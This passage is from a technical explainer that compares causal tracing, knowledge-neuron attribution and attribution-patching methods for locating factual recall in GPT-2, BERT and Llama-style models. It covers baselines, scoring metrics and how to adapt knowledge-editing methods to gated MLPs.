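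Besides withholding information from the restored state, the frozen MLPs may interfere with it, because they keep adding whatever they computed for a meaningless subject. The result for attention only partly rules this out, because attention contributes less at this position to begin with. The test also doesn't identify what the MLPs compute. They might look up the city, or they might first have to combine "Space" and "Needle" into the name of one building, and freezing them would prevent both.

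From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that when GPT-2 recalls a fact, its middle MLPs receive a representation of the subject at its last token and produce properties associated with it. These outputs would accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers would copy the sum to the prediction position. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, partly because earlier research had found that swapping the order of transformer layers changes their behaviour very little. The conjecture fits the weak effects of single layers, but if it is right, a peak in the average trace need not mark a layer with a special role.

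### When an earlier word decides

The decisive states are sometimes at an earlier subject token instead of the last one. For the developer of NTFS, a file system, they are at the last letter of the name, as the hypothesis predicts, but for the developer of Windows Media Player, they are at "Windows". GPT-2 XL relies mainly on "Mitsubishi" to place the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, and restoring "Electric" has little effect.

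The state at "Windows" cannot depend on the later words "Media Player", so the model must be using something it associates with Windows in general. "Microsoft" is a good guess for any product whose name starts that way. Similarly, the title "Madame" largely determines where the model says Madame de Montesson died. In such cases the answer is correct and the trace correctly shows which word produced it, but the model may be inferring the answer from part of the name rather than recalling a fact about the subject. Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly does not exclude these guesses.

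For some prompts, no part of the name matters much. In one low-confidence example, the model's prediction that a musician plays the piano seems to come from the word "performing" in the prompt.

### How the subject is hidden

The amount of noise affects what a trace can detect. Meng and colleagues found that when the noise had the same standard deviation as the embeddings, instead of three times that, the total effect was very small, which left little for any state to restore. Uniform noise and noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings gave weaker effects that were still large enough to trace.

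They also checked whether the last subject token stands out only because it is the last corrupted one. When they added noise to the following token as well, the effects shrank somewhat but were still concentrated at the last subject token.

All these variants use noise, which gives the model embeddings unlike any in its training. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the subject for another of the same kind and length. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

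Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal workings in addition to removing information. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from GPT-2 small and a task that does not involve factual recall. The model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and certain attention heads copy the missing name. On clean sentences, these heads directed 58% of their attention to "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" changed this to 26% on "Mary" and 21% on the first "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" left the heads working normally, with the two names' roles swapped. Restoring another group of heads that guide them fully repaired the prediction after a replacement, but only about half repaired it after noise.

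Replacement might give smaller effects for a simpler reason. A noisy subject supports no particular answer, so a restored state has little to outweigh, whereas a corrupted prompt that names the Kinkakuji Temple contains intact evidence for "Kyoto". Replacement also preserves whatever the two subjects have in common, such as being famous landmarks, so restoring that information makes no difference. On this view, noise measures the effect of all the information about the subject that the model needs to answer, while replacement measures only the effect of the information that favors Paris over Kyoto.

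Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory. On addition and subtraction problems in the larger model GPT-J, replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. They recommend replacement wherever a suitable subject with the same number of tokens exists.

### How the answer is scored

Meng and colleagues scored each restoration by the probability of the correct answer. Another option is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a specific wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Kyoto". Logits are the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The choice of metric strongly affects which tokens appear important. For GPT-2 XL, with windows of five MLPs, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

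| How they hid the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the last subject token ranked below the middle subject tokens. The sums are a rough measure because they include the lowest layers, and GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects almost any task. Even so, the last subject token's importance depends partly on the score.

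The softmax function explains how this can happen. Suppose only two answers are possible. Raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 increases the probability of the correct answer from 1.8% to 11.9%, a gain of about 10 points. Raising it from −2 to 0 increases the probability to 50%, a gain of 38 points. When the corrupted run starts at a low probability, measuring effects in probability therefore exaggerates strong effects relative to weak ones, which can sharpen a peak.

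Probability also cannot fall below zero. If the corrupted run gives "Seattle" 8%, restoring a state can lower that by at most 8 points, so parts of the network that reduce the probability of the correct answer are hard to detect. Logit difference avoids this problem. It also cancels out the effect of a state that raises the logits of all city names equally. Zhang and Nanda prefer it for these reasons, although the result then depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses.

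### Rewording the prompt

If the peak of a trace marked where the model stores a fact, rewording the prompt should not move it. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts and use it to try several wordings on GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Layer indicated by the trace |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
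| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

The prompts whose traces peak at layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so in a decoder the clean states at "Tower" are identical at every layer. If both peaks lie at that token, the four-layer difference must come from the later words, which determine how the rest of the network uses the information about the tower, or from chance differences in the noise. It cannot mean that the model retrieves that information at a different depth.

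Benz and colleagues also converted each layer's states into a ranking of the vocabulary. "Seattle" was among the top ten words as early as layer 2 or 3 in the two prompts that end in "downtown", but not in the prompt that ends in "of". The early appearance therefore probably comes from an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", not from the Space Needle. A trace would not attribute this part of the prediction to the subject, because the corrupted run keeps the word "downtown".

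These are a few hand-picked cases, and the authors say that firm conclusions would need a larger study. The results tended to fall in a similar region of the network, but a range from layer 12 to layer 20 is too wide to identify a single layer. This matters for an editor such as ROME, which changes only one layer.

### Tracing sets of parts

Meng and colleagues use windows that contain only neighbouring layers. GPT-2 XL has about 6.5 billion possible sets of ten MLPs, and a sliding window tests at most 48 of them. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for influential sets whose members need not be neighbours. In GPT-2 small, they changed pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers on prompts about gender bias, and found that the joint effect could be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Ranking heads or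 layers by their individual effects can therefore miss the best combination.

Their procedure reverses the original one. They start from the clean run and insert states from the corrupted run, so they measure what the model loses rather than what it regains. The two directions can give different results. If a prediction needs two parts at once, restoring only one doesn't recover it, but corrupting either one ruins it. If either part is enough, restoring one recovers the prediction, but corrupting only one does no harm.

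To avoid testing every set, Yan and colleagues give each part $i$ a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its corrupted state enters the clean run:

$$h_i^{\text{mixed}} = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,h_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Gradient descent then adjusts all the $m_i$ together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the effect under study, such as the fall in the probability of the correct answer. The first term shrinks as the effect grows. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the set small, and the $\lambda_2$ term pushes each $m_i$ towards 0 or 1, so that a part ends up either in the set or out of it. The search increases both penalties gradually and stops when the number of parts with $m_i$ above 0.5 is small enough.

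On a gender-bias test with GPT-2 medium, the search chose 10% of the attention heads and scored 0.203. Taking the individually strongest heads gave 0.191, and adding the most helpful head one at a time gave 0.208. The one-at-a-time method needed almost six hours to reach 40% of the heads, while the search took about a minute and a half.

The results for facts are harder to interpret. They come from 200 CounterFact prompts and only two models, GPT-2 small and the smaller DistilGPT2. The parts are single coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, 768 per layer, which Yan and colleagues call neurons although they come after the last weight matrix, not before it. In GPT-2 small, choosing up to 2.5% of them by the search gave a score of 755.95, while choosing the individually strongest gave 27.49. The paper defines the score as a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the published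 numbers must be on some other scale and can at most be used to rank the methods.

The search also chooses one set for all 200 prompts, so it cannot show where the model stores any particular fact. The score does not penalize damage to unrelated text, and corrupting hundreds of coordinates might lower the probability of "Seattle" just by disrupting the model's predictions in general.

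## Why do the two methods point to different places?

Dai and colleagues found the important neurons mostly in the top layers of BERT, whereas Meng and colleagues found the important states in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, since BERT-base has only 12 layers and reads text in both directions. But the two methods could also point to different locations in the same model, because they measure different things. The table compares them for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of eight tokens.

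| | Knowledge attribution | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One MLP neuron, a single number | One state of 1,600 numbers, or the outputs of ten neighbouring layers |
| Position | The prediction position | Every token |
| Direction | Takes an activation away from a working run | Restores a state to a broken run |
| Baseline | An activation of zero | States computed from a noisy subject |
| Cost | 960 forward and 960 backward passes | 3,851 forward passes |

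The compute estimate for knowledge attribution is based on 20 steps for each of the 48 layers, assuming the activations of all neurons in a layer are changed together. Tracing takes one clean run, ten corrupted runs and 3,840 restored runs, but no backward passes, which compute gradients.

The amount of compute required helps explain the choice of unit. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, or 307,200 at each token. Restoring them one at a time across eight tokens, with ten noise samples for each, would take about 24.6 million forward passes. Gradients avoid this computation, so researchers who use them can study much smaller units.

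The size of the unit each method scores also affects what looks important. Suppose that 50 neurons each supply a fiftieth of what the model needs to answer "Seattle". Restoring the state that contains all their contributions recovers the answer, so causal tracing would give that state a high score. Silencing any one of the neurons has little effect, so knowledge attribution would give each a low score and rank them all below a single neuron elsewhere with a moderate effect.

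### Two neurons, three scores

The direction of the test matters when parts can replace one another or need one another. Take two neurons with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let the probability of the correct answer be

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(b + 3a_1 + 3a_2), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both activations are 1 in the working run and 0 in the broken one. The constant $b$ stands for the rest of the network. With $b = -1$, the probability is 0.99 with both neurons active, 0.88 with one and 0.27 with neither, so either neuron alone is almost enough. With $b = -5$, the three probabilities are 0.73, 0.12 and 0.01, so both neurons are necessary.

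| Score of one neuron | Either nearly suffices ($b = -1$) | Both needed ($b = -5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating it in the working run | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients over both neurons | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gain from restoring it in the broken run | 0.61 | 0.11 |

In both cases, the two neurons together add 0.72 to the probability. Restoration measures what a neuron adds when the other is absent, and ablation measures what it adds when the other is present. Because the neurons are interchangeable, integrated gradients assign each one half of the total in both cases, so this method cannot distinguish the two cases.

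Ablation therefore tends to miss redundant parts, and restoration tends to miss parts that work only together. The threshold that Dai and colleagues use can make ablation miss even more. If some other neuron scored 0.60 on the same prompt, the cut-off would be 0.12, and both redundant neurons would fall below it. Restoring single MLP outputs may have had so little effect in GPT-2 XL because those outputs work only together. Restoring both neurons together gains 3.2 times the sum of the separate gains when the model needs both, but only 0.6 times that sum when either nearly suffices. The ratios that Zhang and Nanda measured for windows of MLPs were all above 1, which resembles the case where the model needs both neurons.

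The choice of score can also produce this pattern. In this example, the log-odds of the answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal $b + 3a_1 + 3a_2$, so each neuron contributes exactly 3 to the log-odds, however one tests it and whatever the value of $b$. The neurons interact only through the final conversion into a probability. In a real network, later layers may also compensate for a missing part or respond only when several parts are present, and changing the score would not remove those interactions.

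The term "activation patching" can mean copying activations in either direction between a clean run and a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list both "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" among its other names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes patching as copying corrupted activations into a clean run, but Meng and colleagues did the reverse.

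The example uses zero as the baseline, but causal tracing uses the activations from a run with a noisy subject. A neuron that promotes city names after "is in downtown", whatever the building, could get a high score from knowledge attribution. Restoring it in causal tracing would change nothing, because it already has its clean value in the corrupted run. Tracing detects only parts whose activations vary with the subject, while a zero baseline also picks up parts that help with the relation for every subject.

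### Estimating a restoration from a gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a way to estimate the effects of patches without running each one. Applied to causal tracing, the estimate for a state $h$ is:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_h P$$

The gradient $\nabla_h P$ comes from the corrupted run and contains the slope of the answer's probability with respect to each coordinate of $h$. The formula assumes that these slopes stay constant between the corrupted state and the clean state. For one noise sample, two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all 384 states and for every neuron at every token.

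Attribution patching is closely related to knowledge attribution. Zhang and colleagues show that using attribution patching to estimate the effect of setting an activation to zero gives the activation times its gradient, apart from the sign. Averaging the gradient over the whole path, rather than taking it at one point, gives integrated gradients. "How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?" uses EAP-IG, which takes its baseline from patching and its averaging from integrated gradients. The method multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by a gradient averaged over several points between the two inputs.

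Another combination would use conductance, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network. Here the researcher gradually changes the input and lets each neuron follow:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(n_i) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial n_i}\,\frac{d n_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

If the input moved from the noisy subject embeddings to the clean ones, conductance would measure how much of the recovered probability passes through each neuron. This would combine the noisy baseline used in causal tracing with the neuron-level analysis used in knowledge attribution.

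Attribution patching can be inaccurate because it assumes a straight-line relationship. In the two-neuron example, the slope in the broken run predicts a gain of 0.59 for $b = -1$, close to the true 0.61. For $b = -5$, it predicts 0.02 instead of 0.11, because the sigmoid is nearly flat where the broken run starts. Attribution patching makes parts that are needed together look even less important than actually restoring each one does.

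Tests on language models have also found large errors. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between parts of a model and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice the true effects. In the most extreme case, the effect levelled off as the activation approached its corrupted value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated it. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching can miss important parts of a model, although it still did better than the other fast methods they tried.

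Two recent papers try to correct the estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to the curvature of the output and adds a second-order term. In the two-neuron example with $b = -5$, such a term raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.05, though the neuron's change in that example is large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, which suggests measuring those few exactly and estimating the rest. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe gradients as a quick way to screen parts before testing them with real interventions.

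### What information reaches each position

None of this corrects for knowledge attribution examining only a single position. In a decoder, activations at the last subject token don't depend on the relation words that follow, so a neuron there has the same activation whether those words concern the Space Needle's city or its height. The neuron's attribution score may still differ between the two facts, because later layers use the activation differently.

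The model can combine the subject with the relation at the prediction position, so a neuron there can respond to one fact about the Space Needle and not to the others. Dai and colleagues were looking for neurons specific to single facts, which in a decoder are more likely to be found at this position.

Position also helps explain why their neurons are in the upper layers. At "downtown", the model has no information about the Space Needle until attention brings it there. In GPT-2 XL, attention at the prediction position has its largest effect around layer 32 of 48. MLP neurons well below that layer probably receive little information about which building the prompt describes. Neurons that depend on the subject should therefore appear mostly in the upper layers at this position, even if the model retrieves its information about the building in much earlier layers and at a different position.

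BERT has a similar delay because attention has to bring information about the subject to the mask token. Its subject tokens can receive information about the relation, so neurons specific to a fact could exist at those tokens too, but Dai and colleagues scored only the neurons at the mask.

Tracing covers both positions and also shows strong effects in upper layers at the prediction position, so the two methods disagree less here than their best-known findings suggest. But in GPT-2 XL this upper-layer effect comes largely from attention, and knowledge attribution scores only MLP neurons.

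### Three stages of recall

The two methods might be detecting different stages of one process if the last subject token supplies information that the prediction position later uses. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give an account of recall that can be used to check this idea in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They intervened on the attention links between positions and found that information reaches the prediction position at two critical points, first from the relation words and then from the subject. They divide recall into three stages.

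| Stage | Where it happens | Causal tracing | Knowledge attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment: early MLPs add many attributes of the subject | Last subject token | Can detect it | Does not score this position |
| Relation propagation: information about the relation moves to the prediction position | From the relation words | Misses most of it, because the relation words stay intact | Can detect its effect on later neurons |
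| Attribute extraction: attention heads select the attribute that fits the relation | Prediction position | Can detect it | Does not score attention heads |

Causal tracing fits this account well. The MLP effect at the last subject token matches enrichment, and the later attention effect matches extraction. However, Geva, Bastings and colleagues attribute enrichment to early MLPs, while the MLP effect in GPT-2 XL peaks around layer 17. They also found that the attention heads that extract an attribute often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. On this view, attention does more than copy what the MLPs have retrieved, whereas Meng and colleagues gave it only that copying role.

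Knowledge neurons are MLP neurons at the prediction position, mostly in upper layers, so many of them probably act on information that attention has already brought there. They don't correspond to any of the three stages, but they might strengthen the extracted attribute, combine it with the relation, or turn it into a particular word. In BERT, facts with the same relation shared far more knowledge neurons than facts with different relations, which supports some role for the relation.

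*Darkness Visible* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It applied the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to 20 prompts at layer 11 of a model with 3,072 neurons per layer. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring in at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of a prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that the paper had already identified as routing information, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. The paper concludes that knowledge neurons control which information passes through and do not store facts.

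The result shows that neurons can score highly without being specific to a fact. It applies less directly to the final sets that Dai and colleagues selected, which were much smaller and included only neurons that qualified under most wordings. Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the answer by 8.0 points on average. This is hard to reconcile with the scores, because a positive single-neuron score means that silencing the neuron lowers that probability. Either the ranking included negative scores, or the scores were computed along a path on which many neurons changed together, or silencing 20 neurons at once had a very different effect from silencing each alone.

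The stages may also overlap. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some information about the subject reaches the relation words before attention heads extract the attribute. One experiment stopped earlier relation words from attending to the subject, then examined what one head took from the relation words. For "Mike Trout plays the sport of", the correct sport fell from second to fourth place in the head's output, as expected if the relation words normally carry some of the answer. But for Michael Jordan, the correct sport rose from second to first.

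A more direct test of the two-stage explanation would be to block information about the subject from reaching the prediction position, whether directly from the subject's tokens or through the words in between. In a decoder, this would leave every state at the last subject token unchanged. The knowledge neurons' activations should change sharply if the neurons depend on what was retrieved at that token, but stay much the same if the neurons mainly respond to the relation.

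### Do the methods agree on the same position and unit?

Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with integrated gradients on five facts. They computed integrated gradients in 50 steps for whole hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs at every token, and plotted the magnitudes. The plots looked scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle-layer MLPs. This is evidence against one way of using integrated gradients, but it does not test knowledge attribution, because they did not score individual neurons.

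Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, obtained the opposite result with a simpler gradient score. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in masked tokens, and they generate text by filling in a masked answer over several steps. Like BERT, they use context on both sides. Park and Jo studied two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on facts that the models answered correctly. For the MLP output $m$ at each token and layer, they multiplied each coordinate by its slope and added up the products:

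$$\mathrm{score}(m) = \sum_j m_j\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial m_j}$$

The average size of this score was largest at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, as in causal tracing. The rank correlation between the two methods across layers at that token was 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Setting ten neighbouring MLP outputs to zero gave correlations with tracing of 0.95 and 0.98.

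These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because Park and Jo first combined the gradient scores into windows of ten layers to match the other two methods. The overlapping windows smooth each curve, and two smooth curves that rise early and then decline will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail. The agreement on the last subject token is more informative because the windows don't smooth the scores across tokens.

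Meng and colleagues may have seen no such pattern because of how they combined coordinates. They plotted the norm of each state's scores, which ignores signs. If one coordinate contributes 0.3 and another −0.3, the norm is 0.42, although the two cancel out. Park and Jo summed the scores, which gives zero in that case and is closer to the effect of removing the whole vector. Park and Jo also averaged over many facts, while Meng and colleagues judged five individual maps by eye. No one has varied these choices separately on the same model, so it isn't clear which matters most.

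Park and Jo's result is nevertheless the best evidence here on why the original methods disagree. Like knowledge attribution, their gradient score starts from a working run and uses a baseline of zero. But it covers every token and treats each MLP's output as one unit, and it points to the same place as tracing. This suggests that the choice of tokens and unit explains more of the disagreement than the starting run or baseline. It also makes it less likely that the upper-layer result comes from BERT using context on both sides, because LLaDA and Dream do too.

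There is less reason to expect agreement on single neurons. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five Qwen and Gemma models a record with a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. They ranked neurons once by causal effect, measured by how much silencing each neuron lowered the log-probability of the correct answer, and once by correlation, measured by how well its activation distinguished these questions from ordinary ones.

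| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron |
| Qwen3-8B | Same attention head, different neuron |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same attention head, different neuron |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same attention head, different neuron |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different attention heads |

Agreement on the head means little for Qwen3-8B, because only one of its heads had passed the earlier tests and both rankings had to choose from it. Agreement in one model out of five is also weak evidence about causal tracing and knowledge neurons. The "neurons" in this study are single dimensions of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons, and the models copy the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. The correlational ranking also does not use integrated gradients. It is closer to selecting neurons by activation, which Dai and colleagues used only as a comparison.

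The study is more useful as a warning that single neurons can be much less informative than a whole head. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used the whole output of the selected head separated the two kinds of question perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 (0.5 is chance). The best neuron in the causal ranking reached 0.665, while neurons drawn at random from all the candidate heads averaged 0.728. Kadir and colleagues suggest that the head needs most of its 128 dimensions together. For three of the other models, they suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, but they did not silence groups of neurons to check.

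## How was the knowledge-neuron method adapted to Llama-style models?

Dai and colleagues built knowledge attribution for BERT-base. Adapting it to a decoder requires changing almost everything except the score, which still works because one can overwrite a neuron's activation and measure the effect on the probability of the answer.

| | BERT-base | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction position | Mask token | Last token of the prompt |
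| Answer | One token | Often several tokens |
| Neuron | Output of GELU | Product of the gate and a second projection |
| Neurons at that position | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 | 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 |
| Embeddings for reading and predicting words | One shared matrix | Two separate matrices |

Two public programs implement the method for decoders. *knowledge-neurons*, from the research group EleutherAI, supports BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-Neo, but no model with a gated MLP. *EasyEdit*, a toolkit from the research group ZJUNLP that offers many editing methods through one interface, includes the KN edit and lists that edit's memory use on Llama-2-7B.

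### From the mask to the end of the prompt

For GPT-style models, *knowledge-neurons* scores the neurons at the last token of the prompt by default and expects the answer to follow immediately. Many PARAREL templates put the answer earlier in the sentence, so the documentation describes that dataset as inapplicable to these models and lists finding a replacement as an open task. The filter for knowledge neurons relies on varied wordings to remove neurons that respond to the wording. If all the prompts have to end just before "Dublin", they tend to resemble one another, and the filter removes fewer of those neurons.

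ZJUNLP's *KN*, the EasyEdit documentation page for this editor, gives an example with only one question per fact, such as "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" The filter has no other wordings to compare unless the program generates them itself. The example also supplies the new answer, "University of Michigan", but not the old one. Knowledge attribution needs the old answer because it looks for the neurons that promote that answer, and the page does not explain what the program scores without it. Users who want to reproduce the original method should supply both the old answer and several wordings of each question.

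Longer answers need a rule of their own. For an answer of $T$ tokens, *knowledge-neurons* computes integrated gradients once per token and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Attr}_t(n)$$

The mean gives every token the same weight, although later tokens may have little to do with the fact. Once a model has produced the first piece of "Johannesburg", the remaining pieces mostly just complete the spelling. In an invented example with three tokens, a neuron that helps choose the city scores 0.12, 0 and 0, for a mean of 0.04. A neuron that helps complete the name scores 0, 0.09 and 0.09, for a mean of 0.06, so it ranks higher. Scoring only the first token would avoid this, but "San" alone does not distinguish San Francisco from San Diego.

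### The neuron in a gated MLP

A gated neuron's activation is $n = ab$, where $a$ is the gate after SiLU and $b$ is the second projection. An implementation could score either $n$ or only $a$.

With a baseline of zero, the two options give the same attribution score. Reducing $a$ to zero while $b$ stays fixed also reduces the product to zero, so both scores equal $P(ab) - P(0)$. The same holds when all the neurons in a layer are scaled together, because scaling every gate by $\alpha$ scales every product by $\alpha$. The choice does affect a ranking by activation, because the size of the gate alone leaves out $b$.

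The choice between changing the whole product and changing only the gate also matters with any other baseline. Suppose that the gate is $a = 2$ and the other factor is $b = -1.5$ on the actual prompt, while both are 1 on the baseline prompt. The product then moves from 1 to −3. Changing only the gate, with $b$ fixed at −1.5, moves the product from −1.5 to −3, which is a different intervention and can give a different score.

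### A search ten times as large

Llama-2-7B has 9.6 times as many candidate neurons as BERT-base. With 20 steps and one neuron moving at a time, a single prompt requires 7,045,120 slopes. Moving all the neurons in a layer together takes 640 backward passes per prompt, compared with 240 for BERT-base, and each pass goes through a much larger model. *EasyEdit* lists 42 GB of memory for the KN edit on Llama-2-7B and 31 GB for ROME. On GPT-2 XL, KN uses 12 GB and ROME uses 10 GB.

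The number of neurons selected per fact also needs rethinking. Dai and colleagues chose their target of two to five by hand, and there is no reason it should suit a model that can spread a fact over many more neurons. Four neurons are about one in 9,000 of BERT-base's candidates but one in 88,000 of Llama-2-7B's.

### Writing the answer with the wrong embedding

BERT and GPT-2 use the same matrix to embed input words and to score words as predictions, while Llama-2-7B uses a separate matrix for each. Each word $w$ in Llama-2-7B therefore has an input embedding $e_w$, which the model looks up when the word appears in the input, and an output embedding $u_w$, which the model compares with the final vector to score the word as a prediction.

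The KN edit adds $S(8e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$ to the residual stream, where $S$ is the sum of the edited neurons' activations in a layer. If one ignores later layers and normalisation, the score of the new answer changes by

$$\Delta = S\,(8\,u_{\text{new}}\cdot e_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{new}}\cdot e_{\text{old}})$$

With a shared matrix, $u_{\text{new}} = e_{\text{new}}$, and the first term is eight times the squared length of the embedding. The second term can outweigh it only if the old answer's embedding is more than eight times as long as the new one's. Below that ratio, the new answer's score rises whenever $S$ is positive. With separate matrices, $u_{\text{new}} \cdot e_{\text{new}}$ can be large, near zero or negative, and the edit may favour an unrelated word.

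The two embeddings need not agree. A model without any layers, for example, would have to predict the next word directly from the current one, so the input embedding of "San" should score highly for "Francisco" and not for "San". In a model with layers, they can turn an input embedding into a prediction of the same word, as they do when the model copies a name from earlier in the text. But after an edit in the top layers, few layers remain to do this.

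The obvious fix is to use $u_{\text{new}}$ and $u_{\text{old}}$ instead. Llama also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight just before scoring, so a more exact version would include those weights. The factors 1 and 8 would need to be retuned, because Dai and colleagues set them for BERT.

Gating causes another problem, even when the edit uses the right matrix. A gated neuron with a negative activation can make the answer more likely by subtracting its row $v_i$, which gives it a positive attribution score, so the method selects it. But if its activation is −3, the KN edit adds $-3(8e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$ to the layer's output, which pushes away from the new answer and towards the old one. This problem hardly arises in BERT, where activations barely fall below zero. In Llama, the edit should have the opposite sign for neurons with negative activations.

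Not all implementations follow the original rule. According to its documentation, *knowledge-neurons* replaces each selected row with the word embedding of the target, so $v_i$ becomes $e_{\text{new}}$. The layer's output then changes by $\sum_i n_i(e_{\text{new}} - v_i)$, which also removes the old row's contribution. "The word embedding" is unambiguous there because the supported models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. ZJUNLP's page for the KN edit does not specify which matrix to use for Llama or which embedding represents an answer of several words. If a KN edit fails on Llama, the cause may therefore be the wrong embedding rather than the wrong neurons. Running the edit once with each matrix on the same neurons would distinguish between the two explanations.

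### A baseline from altered prompts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, changed the score itself. Their method, architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients (AMIG), replaces the baseline of zero with activations from altered versions of the prompt. Each version hides one word. In BERT-type models a mask token takes the word's place, and in decoders an end-of-sequence token does. If $n'_k$ is the neuron's activation when word $k$ is hidden, its score for that word is

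$$\mathrm{Attr}_k(n) = (\bar n - n'_k)\int_0^1 P'\big(n'_k + \alpha(\bar n - n'_k)\big)\,d\alpha$$

When only this neuron's activation changes, the integral again has an exact value, $P(\bar n) - P(n'_k)$. AMIG then measures how much $P$ falls when the neuron is given the activation it would have had without word $k$. An always-active neuron whose activation is the same on every version of the prompt therefore scores zero. This brings the method closer to causal tracing, whose baseline also comes from a prompt with part of it hidden.

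AMIG only partly resembles causal tracing, because it adds up the scores for all the words. Hiding "Ireland" tests whether a neuron depends on the subject, while hiding "capital" tests whether it depends on the relation. A neuron that responds only to the relation can therefore still get a high total. Keeping the subject's scores separate would bring the method much closer to causal tracing.

The last step divides each neuron's total by the total for its layer:

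$$\mathrm{Attr}(n_i) = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Attr}_k(n_i)}{\sum_j \sum_k \mathrm{Attr}_k(n_j)}$$

The result is each neuron's share of its layer's total score, and shares from different layers are hard to compare. A neuron that scores 0.05 in a layer with a total of 0.50 gets a share of 0.10, while one that scores 0.01 in a layer with a total of 0.02 gets 0.50. The division can therefore rank neurons in layers that matter little above neurons in layers that matter more. It can also produce very large shares when a layer's positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

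The printed approximation also multiplies the average slope by $\bar n$ instead of $\bar n - n'_k$, the factor in the integral. Taken literally, it would credit the always-active neurons that the new baseline was meant to exclude. *One Mind, Many Tongues*, a later paper with several of the same authors, prints the formula with $\bar n - n'_k$.

Chen and colleagues tested AMIG on m-BERT and on m-GPT, a decoder trained on 61 languages. Neither has a gated MLP. To score each method, they silenced the neurons it selected and divided the average change in the fact's probability by the change for a random fact of another type. They repeated this with the neurons doubled instead of silenced, then added the two ratios. On English facts, AMIG scored slightly higher than the original method, rising from 3.944 to 4.035 in m-BERT and from 5.207 to 5.603 in m-GPT. The gains were larger on Chinese facts,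 from 5.579 to 10.285 in m-BERT and from 5.439 to 7.859 in m-GPT.

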